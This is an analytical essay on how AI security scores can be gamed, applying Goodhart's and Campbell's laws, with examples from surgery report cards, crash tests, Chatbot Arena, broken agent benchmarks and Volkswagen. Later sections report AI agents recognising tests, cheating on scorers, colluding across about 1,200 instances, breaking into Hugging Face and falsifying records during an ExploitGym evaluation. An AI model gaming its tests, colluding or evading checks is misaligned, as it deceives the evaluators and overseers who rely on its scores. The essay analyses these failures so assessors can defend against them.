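### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation looked for something easier to steer. Each set targets for the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash had disturbed all of them, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of what appears to be an account by the British economist Charles Goodhart.

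Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and repeated this wording in Goodhart (2006). The reposted account calls this a "throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Most people know the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is stronger, because Goodhart claimed only a tendency.

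The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law in the 1970s, with more emphasis on people who have something to gain. Campbell's law is that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, in the southern United States, schools paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped measuring what the children knew, and the children lost lesson time they could have spent learning to read. A security grade could likewise mislead the hospital and take up time that engineers would otherwise have spent fixing security problems.

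*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can fail. The examples here apply them to AI security.

- Regressional: anyone who selects by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The top scorer among 100 assistants is probably a good one that was also lucky with the test prompts.
- Extremal: the link holds in the ordinary range and breaks at the extremes. Among ordinary assistants, those that refuse more attacks may well be more secure. An assistant that refuses almost everything would score highest, but doctors might give up on it and paste patient records into an unapproved chatbot.
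- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the link. Vendors with detailed security policies may have fewer breaches because a large security team produces both. If the regulator hands every vendor a ready-made policy, they will all have the document, and the breaches will continue.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals acts on the measure. A vendor learns which jailbreaks the assessor uses and blocks only those.

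These often occur together but need different remedies. A more accurate test reduces the regressional effect but does not address the regulator's ready-made policy. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that the size of the problem depends on how much effort goes into raising the measure. The move from a buyer's preference to a legal requirement therefore matters even if the test stays the same.

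### What a high score predicts

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a product's score M is its true security G plus a random error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Both G and ξ follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), they are independent, and they have the same variance. Measure everything from the average, in units of one standard deviation of true security. The expected security of a product with score m is then

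E(G | M = m) = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ)) = m/2

A product that scores 2 units above average is likely to be only about 1 unit better than average, because the other unit is luck. It also has about an 8% chance of being worse than average. If the test's error variance were a quarter as large, the same score would predict an advantage of 1.6 units.

The committee should still pick the product that scored 2. It has about an 84% chance of being more secure than a product with an average score. In this model the score exaggerates the differences between products, but a higher score is always evidence of better security.

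That reassuring result depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation and shows that the result can fail when very large errors are more common. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true security has, a higher score goes with *lower* true security among the top scorers.

A simpler example shows how rare but large errors can mislead a buyer. Suppose that for 1 product in 100, the marking software counts garbled replies as refusals and adds 10 units to the score. Almost every product that scores 8 will have this error, because a score that high hardly ever occurs without it. Without the extra 10 units, such a product would have scored −2, which predicts a true security of −1. A product that scored 8 is therefore probably less secure than one that scored 2. If a contract depends on the score, some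 vendors will also look for faults like this, and the errors will no longer be rare.

### Effort that moves to the measured work

Even a perfectly accurate test can do harm when it is used as a target. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when one party pays another to do several jobs but can measure only some of them. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the harm arises.

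A vendor's security team has 100 hours a week. It spends x hours on blocking jailbreaks, which the assessor tests, and y hours on preventing data theft, which the assessor does not test. Each job has diminishing returns, so the protection it produces is the square root of the hours. The vendor cares equally about the two because either kind of breach would hurt its reputation. With no reward for the score, it maximises √x + √y and splits the hours evenly. If buyers add a reward b for each unit of measured protection, the vendor maximises

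(1 + b)√x + √y

and its best split is x/y = (1 + b)².

| Reward for the score (b) | Hours on jailbreaks | Hours on data theft | Jailbreak protection | Data theft protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 3.16 | 12.65 |

With a reward of 2, the published score rises by 34%, but total protection falls by 11%. Protection against data theft, which the hospital cares about most, falls by more than half. These losses occur even though nobody has cheated and the jailbreak score is accurate.

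A reward might also lead the vendor to hire more people, but at the 90:10 split the team would have to grow from 100 to 125 hours to restore total protection, and protection against data theft would still be only half its original level. If the vendor could hire as many engineers as it liked at a constant wage, the reward would add hours for jailbreaks without taking any from data theft. The harm comes from the two jobs competing for the same people, which is probably common because good security engineers are scarce. But some work serves both purposes, such as limiting what an assistant can do after an attacker has taken control of it, and a reward for one would then help the other.

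Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. By the same reasoning, a hospital that worries mainly about data theft might do better to pay nothing extra for a high jailbreak score, however accurate it is.

### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published rates for both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been, so that hospitals would not look bad for taking difficult cases. But analysts can adjust only for what their data contain, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more about that patient's condition than the data show.

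In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects using 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. They compared changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country, following everyone who had the surgery and everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so a surgeon can turn down a risky patient, but hospitals have very little control over who has a heart attack. If surgeons were avoiding sicker patients, the surgery group would become healthier and the heart attack group would not.

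Relative to other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill, judging by their hospital use in the year before, while heart attack patients did not. More heart attack patients received bypass surgery than before, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones.

Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point, from a base of 5.5%. The effect on deaths is less clear, since one version of the analysis found a rise of 0.8 points and the other found no significant change.

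Meanwhile, the published figure improved. Among patients who had the surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies, which looked only at these patients, had concluded that the report cards greatly improved care. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to which patients were chosen for surgery. They cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

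The study assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed the national trend. When the team used only three nearby states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant. One benefit of the report cards was that teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases, treated a growing share of the most severely ill heart attack patients. The data cover at most the first four years of either scheme, so they can't rule out that surgeons later responded by improving their skills.

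Dranove and colleagues, who don't conclude that report cards are always harmful, suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation. A hospital cannot then improve its reported results by declining to operate. An assessor of AI systems could similarly rate every product a vendor sells, including those the vendor would rather not submit.

### Carmakers who built stronger cars

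Crash-test ratings are a well-known case of a published score that improved a product. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Only 3 of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested were rated good or acceptable. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and about three quarters of those models were then rated good.

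Drivers of better-rated cars have also been less likely to die in crashes. In IIHS studies of real frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated good in an older frontal test were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. In crashes where another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good in the side test were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Other advantages of well-rated cars may explain some of these differences, but the differences are large.

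The same ratings also show that carmakers can neglect what nobody measures. In 2016, the IIHS repeated its 2012 test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all rated good on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. Several carmakers had apparently strengthened only the side that the test hit. The IIHS began to rate the passenger side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars rated good. The comparison is loose because these were a different class of vehicle, but it suggests that an assessor can correct a gap by testing for it.

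### When a target helps

The crash rating improved cars, while the surgical report card, at least at first, harmed sick patients. One reason for the difference is that the crash test closely resembles the danger. A car that protects a dummy in a crash at 40 miles an hour will usually protect a person in a similar one. Attackers, unlike road hazards, look for weaknesses, so a test of an AI system starts to resemble the danger less as soon as they change their methods. The IIHS added a test when it found that people were still dying in a type of crash that its older tests missed, and an AI assessor would have to add tests far more often.

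It also matters whether cheating costs more than improving. The IIHS normally buys its cars from dealers, so a carmaker cannot send in a specially reinforced one, and the easiest way to get a better rating is usually to build a stronger car. A surgeon who wants a lower death rate can spend years getting better or can decline a patient this afternoon. Let I be the cost of a real improvement, C the cost of faking one, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. A vendor that cares only about money will improve its product if

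I < C + p × F

If a real fix costs $400,000, a fake costs $50,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the chance of getting caught has to be above 35% for faking to cost more on average. An assessor can raise that chance by hiding the test data. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose standard measurements that could serve for conformity assessments under the AI Act. Developers would know the goals and structure of each test but would never see the data. The chance of getting caught may be lower than a regulator admits. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities that have set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may be lenient with people who manipulate it.

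The last difference is who is harmed by what the test leaves out. Every car has a driver, and many have no front passenger, so a rating that improved only the driver's side still saved lives. In New York and Pennsylvania, the patients with the most to lose were those whom surgeons turned away, and they did not appear in the published death rate.

A jailbreak grade would be a poor target for the hospital, because its committee cares most about data theft. If the assessor tested for both jailbreaks and data theft, and buyers rewarded both equally, the vendor in the worked example would go back to spending 50 hours on each. The test would still leave out some kinds of attack, and the vendor would then be under pressure to cut the work that prevents those. The words "in so far as" in the AI Act offer some protection, because a vendor must still meet every cybersecurity requirement that its certificate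 does not cover. But this will help only if the authorities check those requirements, and the first of them does not apply until December 2027.

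## How a score can be raised without making the system more secure

A vendor that moves its engineers from data theft to jailbreaks at least ends up with a product that resists jailbreaks better. Gaming a score means raising it by means that do not raise the security it stands for. Suppose the hospital's favourite vendor has a product that deserves a C and wants a B. It could manipulate any of these:

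- The system submitted: the vendor tests ten versions in private and publishes the best result.
- The training data: it trains the model on the test's own prompts, or on prompts very like them.
- The test configuration: it turns on a strict filter for the test and turns it off for customers, or takes advantage of a fault in the marking software.
- The scope of the claim: it prints a grade for jailbreaks under the heading "Security".
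- The ratings an assessor must judge: it supplies documents that persuade the assessor to call its defences strong.
- The choice of assessor: it tries five assessors and shows buyers only the best result.

The best evidence concerns the first three, and most of it comes from tests of what AI systems can do rather than how secure they are. It is still relevant because both kinds of test usually give a system a set of prompts or tasks and count the results.

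### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that is influential in the industry. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions in private and did not have to publish the results. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

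Picking the best of several results raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good. If each result is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ, the best of N results is on average

true score + e × σ

where e is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it picks its best result. The margins were about 21 points either way, which makes the standard deviation about 11 points. A company that tested 27 identical copies could expect the best one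 to score about 22 points too high.

LMArena estimates the gain at only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible if σ is about 5, which is possible with more votes. LMArena also points out that the gain disappears as new users vote. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

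In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is partly right for security, because if one of a vendor's ten versions really resists attacks better, customers benefit when the vendor picks it. But the vendor will also tend to pick versions that happen to suit the test, and testing with more prompts of the same kind would not reveal that.

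An assessor can remove the luck by retesting the chosen version on new prompts and publishing only the second result. Arena now does something similar. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions privately, but the chosen version's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after its release. Singh and colleagues proposed stricter rules, under which Arena would publish every result and limit how many private versions each company can test at a time, for example to three.

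### Training on the test

Private testing also gives developers training data. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt that Arena users send to that model. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such data by giving a model further training on mixtures that contained different amounts of it. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, when the mixture contained no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The extra training brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

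LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much in the live ranking. The objection is fair, but it gives little reassurance to people who rely on security scores, many of which, like ArenaHard's, come from fixed prompts and an AI judge.

Knowing part of a test can be enough to raise a system's grade. Under AILuminate, a system that gives unsafe answers 0.9 times as often as the reference system earns a Good. If the same system had learned safe answers to half of the prompts, and those prompts were typical of the rest, its failure rate would halve. Its ratio would then be 0.45, which earns a Very Good.

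### Full marks for no work

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley showed how much the test configuration can distort a score. They audited eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents with a program that attacked the scoring process and did none of the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning cites the same research as showing "near-perfect scores" on all eight, which overstates the OSWorld result.

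The Berkeley team blames poor isolation, meaning that the system under test could interfere with the process that marked it. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not enough to prove that a system did the work. The finding doesn't show that any company's published score is false, because the team built its program to interfere with the marking. The hospital's assessor would face a similar problem if it tested the assistant on computers the vendor controls and relied on the vendor's records of the test.

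Some test settings affect the score even when the software has no faults. In many tests of agents, a second AI model plays the customer. Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A vendor that could choose this model could pick one that makes the test easier.

### Does refusing more buy a better score?

A vendor can also try to raise its score by making its assistant refuse more requests. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on jailbreaks and on harmless requests, many of which only sound dangerous. Models that refused more of the harmless requests tended to resist jailbreaks better, but the correlation was only 0.39 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.54). Differences in refusal of harmless requests are therefore associated with about 15% of the variation in jailbreak results. For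 ordinary safety tests, the correlation was 0.22, or about 5% of the variation.

Individual models show how loose the connection is. A higher number is better in both columns, and these models all have newer successors.

| Model | Answers harmless requests | Resists jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Claude-4.5 | 82.3 | 98.5 |
| Claude-3.5 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

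Claude-3.5 refused about a third of the harmless requests but resisted jailbreaks much less well than GPT-5, which refused far fewer. A high refusal rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if a vendor made a given model stricter. An assistant that refused everything would get a perfect jailbreak score, but it would lose points if the assessor penalised refusals of harmless requests, as aiXamine does.

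A system can also earn a good result because it isn't capable enough to give a dangerous answer. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems gave no dangerous answers because they had misunderstood the question. They call such systems "safe by accident". The vendor has done nothing wrong, but the next version may understand the question and answer it.

### Claims, judgements and assessors

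A vendor can mislead buyers with accurate figures. aiXamine can weight its nine sets of tests for different kinds of buyer, such as a health-care provider or a company that wants a coding assistant. Deniz and colleagues tried six such weightings, and GPT-4o's rank varied by 13 places. A vendor could advertise only the ranking that puts its model highest. GPT-5's vendor could also report that the model's overall score was 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o's and leave out that its privacy score was 21.7 points lower.

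Where an assessor has to use judgement, a vendor can try to influence it. In AIVSS, for example, a rating of "strong" for the defences cuts a flaw's score by a third. To get that rating without lying, a vendor can send a thorough report on the defences that work and leave out the others. A second, independent rating would help to expose this, but many evaluators do not report how well their raters agree. Of the 55 papers on testing AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, for any rating used to decide whether a system can go into use or complies with a rule.

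Shopping among assessors works the same way as testing many versions. Suppose a product's true score is 78, a B starts at 80, and assessors' results vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 3. A single assessor would award a B about 25% of the time. A vendor that hired five honest assessors and showed buyers only the best result would get a B about 77% of the time. If assessors had to register every assessment before it began, buyers could see the four results the vendor left out.

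### Fraud, optimisation and honest mistakes

An inflated B misleads the hospital equally however the vendor got it, but the vendor's conduct matters to the choice of remedy. A vendor commits fraud if it knowingly deceives the assessor or the buyers, for instance by submitting a specially hardened version as its ordinary product. Lawful optimisation means using whatever freedom the rules leave, such as testing 27 versions. Honest over-fitting happens when engineers try to make the product more secure and mistake a better score for success. They might fix every failure the practice prompts reveal without noticing that the fixes do little against other attacks.

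Meta's 2025 entry on Chatbot Arena is hard to classify as either fraud or lawful optimisation. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters, and which differed from the version developers could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that Meta had not interpreted the policy as LMArena expected. But the entry's name included the word "Experimental", and LMArena responded by tightening its rules, so this looks more like loose rules and poor disclosure than fraud. Arena's current rules require a company that wants a model listed before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, so a company that did the same thing in that situation would now have to make a false statement.

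The difference between optimising for a test and over-fitting to it by accident can depend on what the engineers know. Suppose a vendor trains its model on all its customers' conversations, and the assessor runs the test through an ordinary customer account. The test prompts end up in the training data, although nobody put them there on purpose. If the engineers later notice that the score rises after each round of training, work out why, and carry on, they are now optimising for the test. An outsider could not tell from the score whether the engineers knew.

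A mistake can also turn into fraud after the test. Suppose a vendor learns in August that the test prompts had leaked into its training data before the June assessment. The B was an honest result in June, but if the vendor keeps advertising it after August without disclosing the leak, it is deceiving its customers. A duty to report leaked prompts would make the line between mistake and fraud much clearer.

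Penalties can deter fraud, and tighter rules can limit optimisation. Neither will help much when engineers have over-fitted a system without knowing it, but a test on new prompts would reveal the over-fitting.

### Volkswagen

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

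The laboratories had measured the cars correctly, but the cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and they did not need to see the software. Regulators then took more than a year to get an admission from the company.

Volkswagen's cars could recognise an official emissions test because it followed a fixed routine. A standard security test has the same weakness. Thousands of requests on a familiar list of dangerous subjects look different from the requests a hospital makes on a normal day, so a dishonest vendor could make its product more careful when it receives them.

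### When the system games its own test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but an AI model may learn to recognise one without anyone intending it. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since, so the best ones can probably do better now.

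A model that recognises a test distorts the score only if it then behaves differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for one form of this, deliberate underperformance, in GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, but that the review also detected many cases of cheating. Deliberate underperformance would hide a dangerous ability. For a security score, the bigger worry is a model that is more careful during tests than in ordinary use, and METR's finding does not settle whether GPT-5 is.

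In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported that they did it to steal solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

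Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the benchmark. Within hours, they found a way to pass anyway by producing the right answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI was not checking how they got their answers, so they could have submitted them and received full marks. But the benchmark's published paper, which they had read, led them to expect such a check, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records it examined, although the falsified entries it saw were small trials.

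Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents were targeting the automatic scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation was limited because OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, and because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as "often-unreliable". The main model involved was an internal one, but The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

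ExploitGym measures hacking skill, so the incident did not give anyone a better security score. Still, it gives assessors a good reason to keep their own record of a test where the tested system cannot reach it. They could also include a few tasks they know to be impossible. An honest system would fail them, and a pass would show that either the system or the test was faulty.

### How well the defences work

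AILuminate keeps one set of prompts secret and publishes another for practice. This makes it harder to train on the test and helps the assessor detect over-fitting. Suppose a system fails 6 of 1,200 practice prompts and 24 of 1,200 secret ones of the same difficulty. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the vendor has probably fitted its product to the practice set, intentionally or not.

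Secret prompts can leak before a test. MLCommons avoids public sources for its prompts and forbids its suppliers from licensing them to anyone else. However, a checklist that Ghosh and colleagues published with version 1.0 shows that MLCommons had not adopted the practice of searching the web for copies. Prompts can also leak during a test. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can record whatever the assessor sends, so a prompt may no longer be secret after its first use.

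The prompts therefore have to be replaced regularly. MLCommons does this, and vendors have to label results from retired versions as obsolete. New prompts cost money and make it harder to compare scores over time, since a fall from Good to Fair could mean that the new prompts are harder. AILuminate's reference system reduces this problem, because harder prompts should lower its score too.

Another option is to generate new attacks for every system, so that vendors cannot memorise them in advance. The company PRISM Eval built a tool that adjusts its prompts according to how the target responds. In an early trial for MLCommons, the success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. The disadvantage is that two products face different attacks, so a buyer can't tell whether the one with the better score had an easier test.

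A ban on tuning to the test is harder to enforce. AILuminate's rules forbid vendors to study its hazard categories and train a system to refuse those topics selectively. But any responsible developer would also train an assistant not to help with weapons, and the two kinds of training can look identical from outside. MLCommons relies on technical checks and periodic declarations from vendors, and even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. If violations are hard to detect, though, the rule will mostly restrain vendors who would have behaved well anyway.

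AILuminate also requires the advertised system to have the same weights, safety features and system prompt (its standing instructions) as the tested one. So if the hospital's vendor built its assistant by adding its own instructions to a model with a good grade, the vendor has to present the assistant as untested.

An assessor can check compliance by buying the product as an ordinary customer and repeating part of the test. If a system failed 0.5% of prompts in the official test, a sample of 200 prompts should produce about one failure. If the product on sale fails 5% of prompts, the sample should produce about ten. If it fails 1%, the sample should produce about two, which is too close to one to show that the product changed. The check would therefore catch a vendor that switches off a filter after the test, but not one that loosens it slightly.

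An anonymous purchase also doesn't help if the model recognises the test prompts. The closest equivalent to West Virginia's road test would be for the hospital to mix a few forged referral letters, with invented patients, into its normal post and see what the assistant does with them.

### Secrecy against openness

Secret prompts prevent outsiders from gaming a test, and they also prevent outsiders from finding out that the test is bad.

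The best argument for keeping a test secret is that a published one can quickly become useless. Once vendors have trained on a prompt, a good answer to it is no longer evidence that the system is secure. Visible scoring rules can also lead to cheating. According to Buntz, METR found in 2025 that models cheated in up to 100% of their attempts at certain tasks where they could see how the scoring worked.

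The best argument for openness comes from experience in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the whole system. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object that people start to depend on the hiding, while the flaws remain and fewer people can find and report them.

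A Berkeley team reported serious faults in eight leading AI benchmarks. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. LMArena announced policy changes after outsiders analysed its data. If a secret security test had similar faults, a careful vendor could fail it and lose a hospital contract with no way to show that the test was wrong.

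The attack on Hugging Face can be cited both for and against openness about scoring. The agents planned their deception around a check they had read about in a published paper, which counts against openness. But secrecy gave them a motive for the attack, because they were looking for clues about the parts of the scoring they could not see.

Kerckhoffs' principle applies to the design of a cipher and not to the key, which the owner keeps secret and can change. An assessor could adopt a similar compromise by publishing its methods, weights and error rates while keeping its current prompts secret. It could publish the prompts when it retires them, so that outsiders can check old scores. Security researchers already follow a similar practice called coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it.

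Unlike a replacement key, a new set of prompts may contain new mistakes, and vendors could win or lose contracts before anyone outside the assessor sees the prompts. The assessor could reduce this risk by publishing a small random sample of the current prompts and no longer counting them in the score. If 5% of the prompts were faulty, a sample of 100 would contain at least one faulty prompt more than 99% of the time. With 12,000 prompts in the test, the assessor would give up less than 1% of them. Someone other than the assessor should draw the sample, because the assessor could leave out the prompts it was least sure about.

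## Who pays for assessment and who cannot get it

Most defences against gaming, such as writing fresh prompts, buying the product anonymously and hiring a second rater, cost the assessor money, and it will usually pass these costs on to the vendor. Suppose a third company, a start-up with eight employees and revenue of €1 million a year, offers the hospital an assistant that has no grade. The assistant may be the most secure of the three, but if the company can't pay for a test, the committee has no easy way to find out.

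Access to assessment depends on who can afford it, whose systems an assessor chooses to test, who may carry out tests, whose languages and risks the tests cover, and who can read and use the results. A lower fee would help a start-up pay for an assessment, but it would not help a patient who writes in Hindi if the tests do not cover Hindi.

### What an assessment costs

Few actual prices are available. One exception is in BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), where the British standards body lists what it would charge for an outside assessment under the EU AI Act. BSI published the list in October 2025, while still working towards designation as an official assessor.

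| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Application, for a company with up to 10 sites | €6,535 |
| Yearly management fee, with 5 hours of support | €2,720 |
| Assessment of the quality management system, per day | €2,390 |
| Review of technical documents, data and models, per day (at least 3 days) | €4,356 |
| Reissue of the certificate after a change | €1,088 |

The number of days depends on the company and the product. Suppose a start-up that counts as a micro-enterprise needs ten days for its quality management system (its procedures for designing, checking and correcting products) and eight for the technical review. With the application and management fees, the first year would cost €68,003 before discounts. BSI takes 20% off for micro-enterprises, 15% for small companies and 10% for medium ones, so the start-up would pay €54,402.

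Security results go out of date quickly, so the vendor also needs re-tests. Suppose BSI spends three days on the quality management system in each later year, and each re-test takes the minimum three days and ends with a reissued certificate.

| | Start-up (revenue of €1 million) | Large firm (revenue of €1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First year | €54,402 (5.4% of revenue) | €68,003 (0.007%) |
| Each later year, with one re-test | €19,237 (1.9%) | €24,046 (0.002%) |
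| Each later year, with a re-test every quarter | €53,211 (5.3%) | €66,514 (0.007%) |

Even after the discount, the first-year fee takes up 800 times as large a share of the start-up's revenue as of the large firm's. With quarterly re-tests, the start-up pays nearly as much every following year. The comparison somewhat understates the large firm's bill, because it probably has more sites and more complicated procedures. But even if it needed five times as many days and paid the top application fee, its bill would be about 0.03% of revenue.

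The assessment fee may be the smaller part of what a company spends on compliance. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from a trade group that lobbies for small technology companies, cites European Commission estimates that compliance for one high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. These estimates depend on what the analyst counts. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a dispute between the Commission and Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation. Mueller's estimate included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which he put at hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left out this cost because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system, and said that counting it would be "misleading".

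That may be right for a company that has made medical devices for twenty years. An eight-person start-up is much less likely to have such a system, so an estimate that is fair for the whole industry can be far too low for a newcomer. At €200,000, the system would cost the start-up a fifth of a year's revenue, not counting BSI's fees.

For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the vendor may carry out the assessment itself, so many small companies will never pay BSI's fees, though they still have to pay for the preparation. Prices for HITRUST's AI certification and AIUC-1 are harder to find, so a start-up may have to ask for quotes before deciding whether a contract is worth bidding for.

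### Relief for small companies

The AI Act requires assessors to take small companies' needs into account and to reduce fees for these companies "proportionately to their size, market size and other relevant indicators" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 62*). If the fee fell in proportion to revenue, the start-up would pay €68, and no assessor could work for that unless somebody else covered the difference. BSI's actual discount lowers the start-up's first-year cost from 6.8% of its revenue to 5.4%.

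The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, states that delays in standards and assessment arrangements had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. It extends several kinds of help to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. They can now use simplified technical documents, which official assessors must accept, and a quality management system scaled to their size. They also get lower caps on fines and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. BSI's price list, which predates the change, includes no discount for them.

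ACT had asked for much of this and welcomed it, but points out that a later deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper. It also doubts that there will be enough designated assessors by December 2027, when the first high-risk rules start to apply. The European Parliament's research service also identifies delays in designating assessors as a bottleneck (EPRS, 2026).

A shortage would probably hurt small companies most. BSI offers a "dedicated" technical review, with more predictable scheduling, for €10,925 a day instead of €4,356. An eight-day review then costs €87,400 instead of €34,848, which a large firm can easily pay. If the start-up spends €80,000 a month and cannot sell its product until the certificate arrives, a month's delay costs it more than the whole discounted fee.

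### Whose systems an assessor chooses

Some assessors test products without waiting for vendors to apply. The vendor may then pay nothing, but the assessor's choice of products determines which vendors have a score to show.

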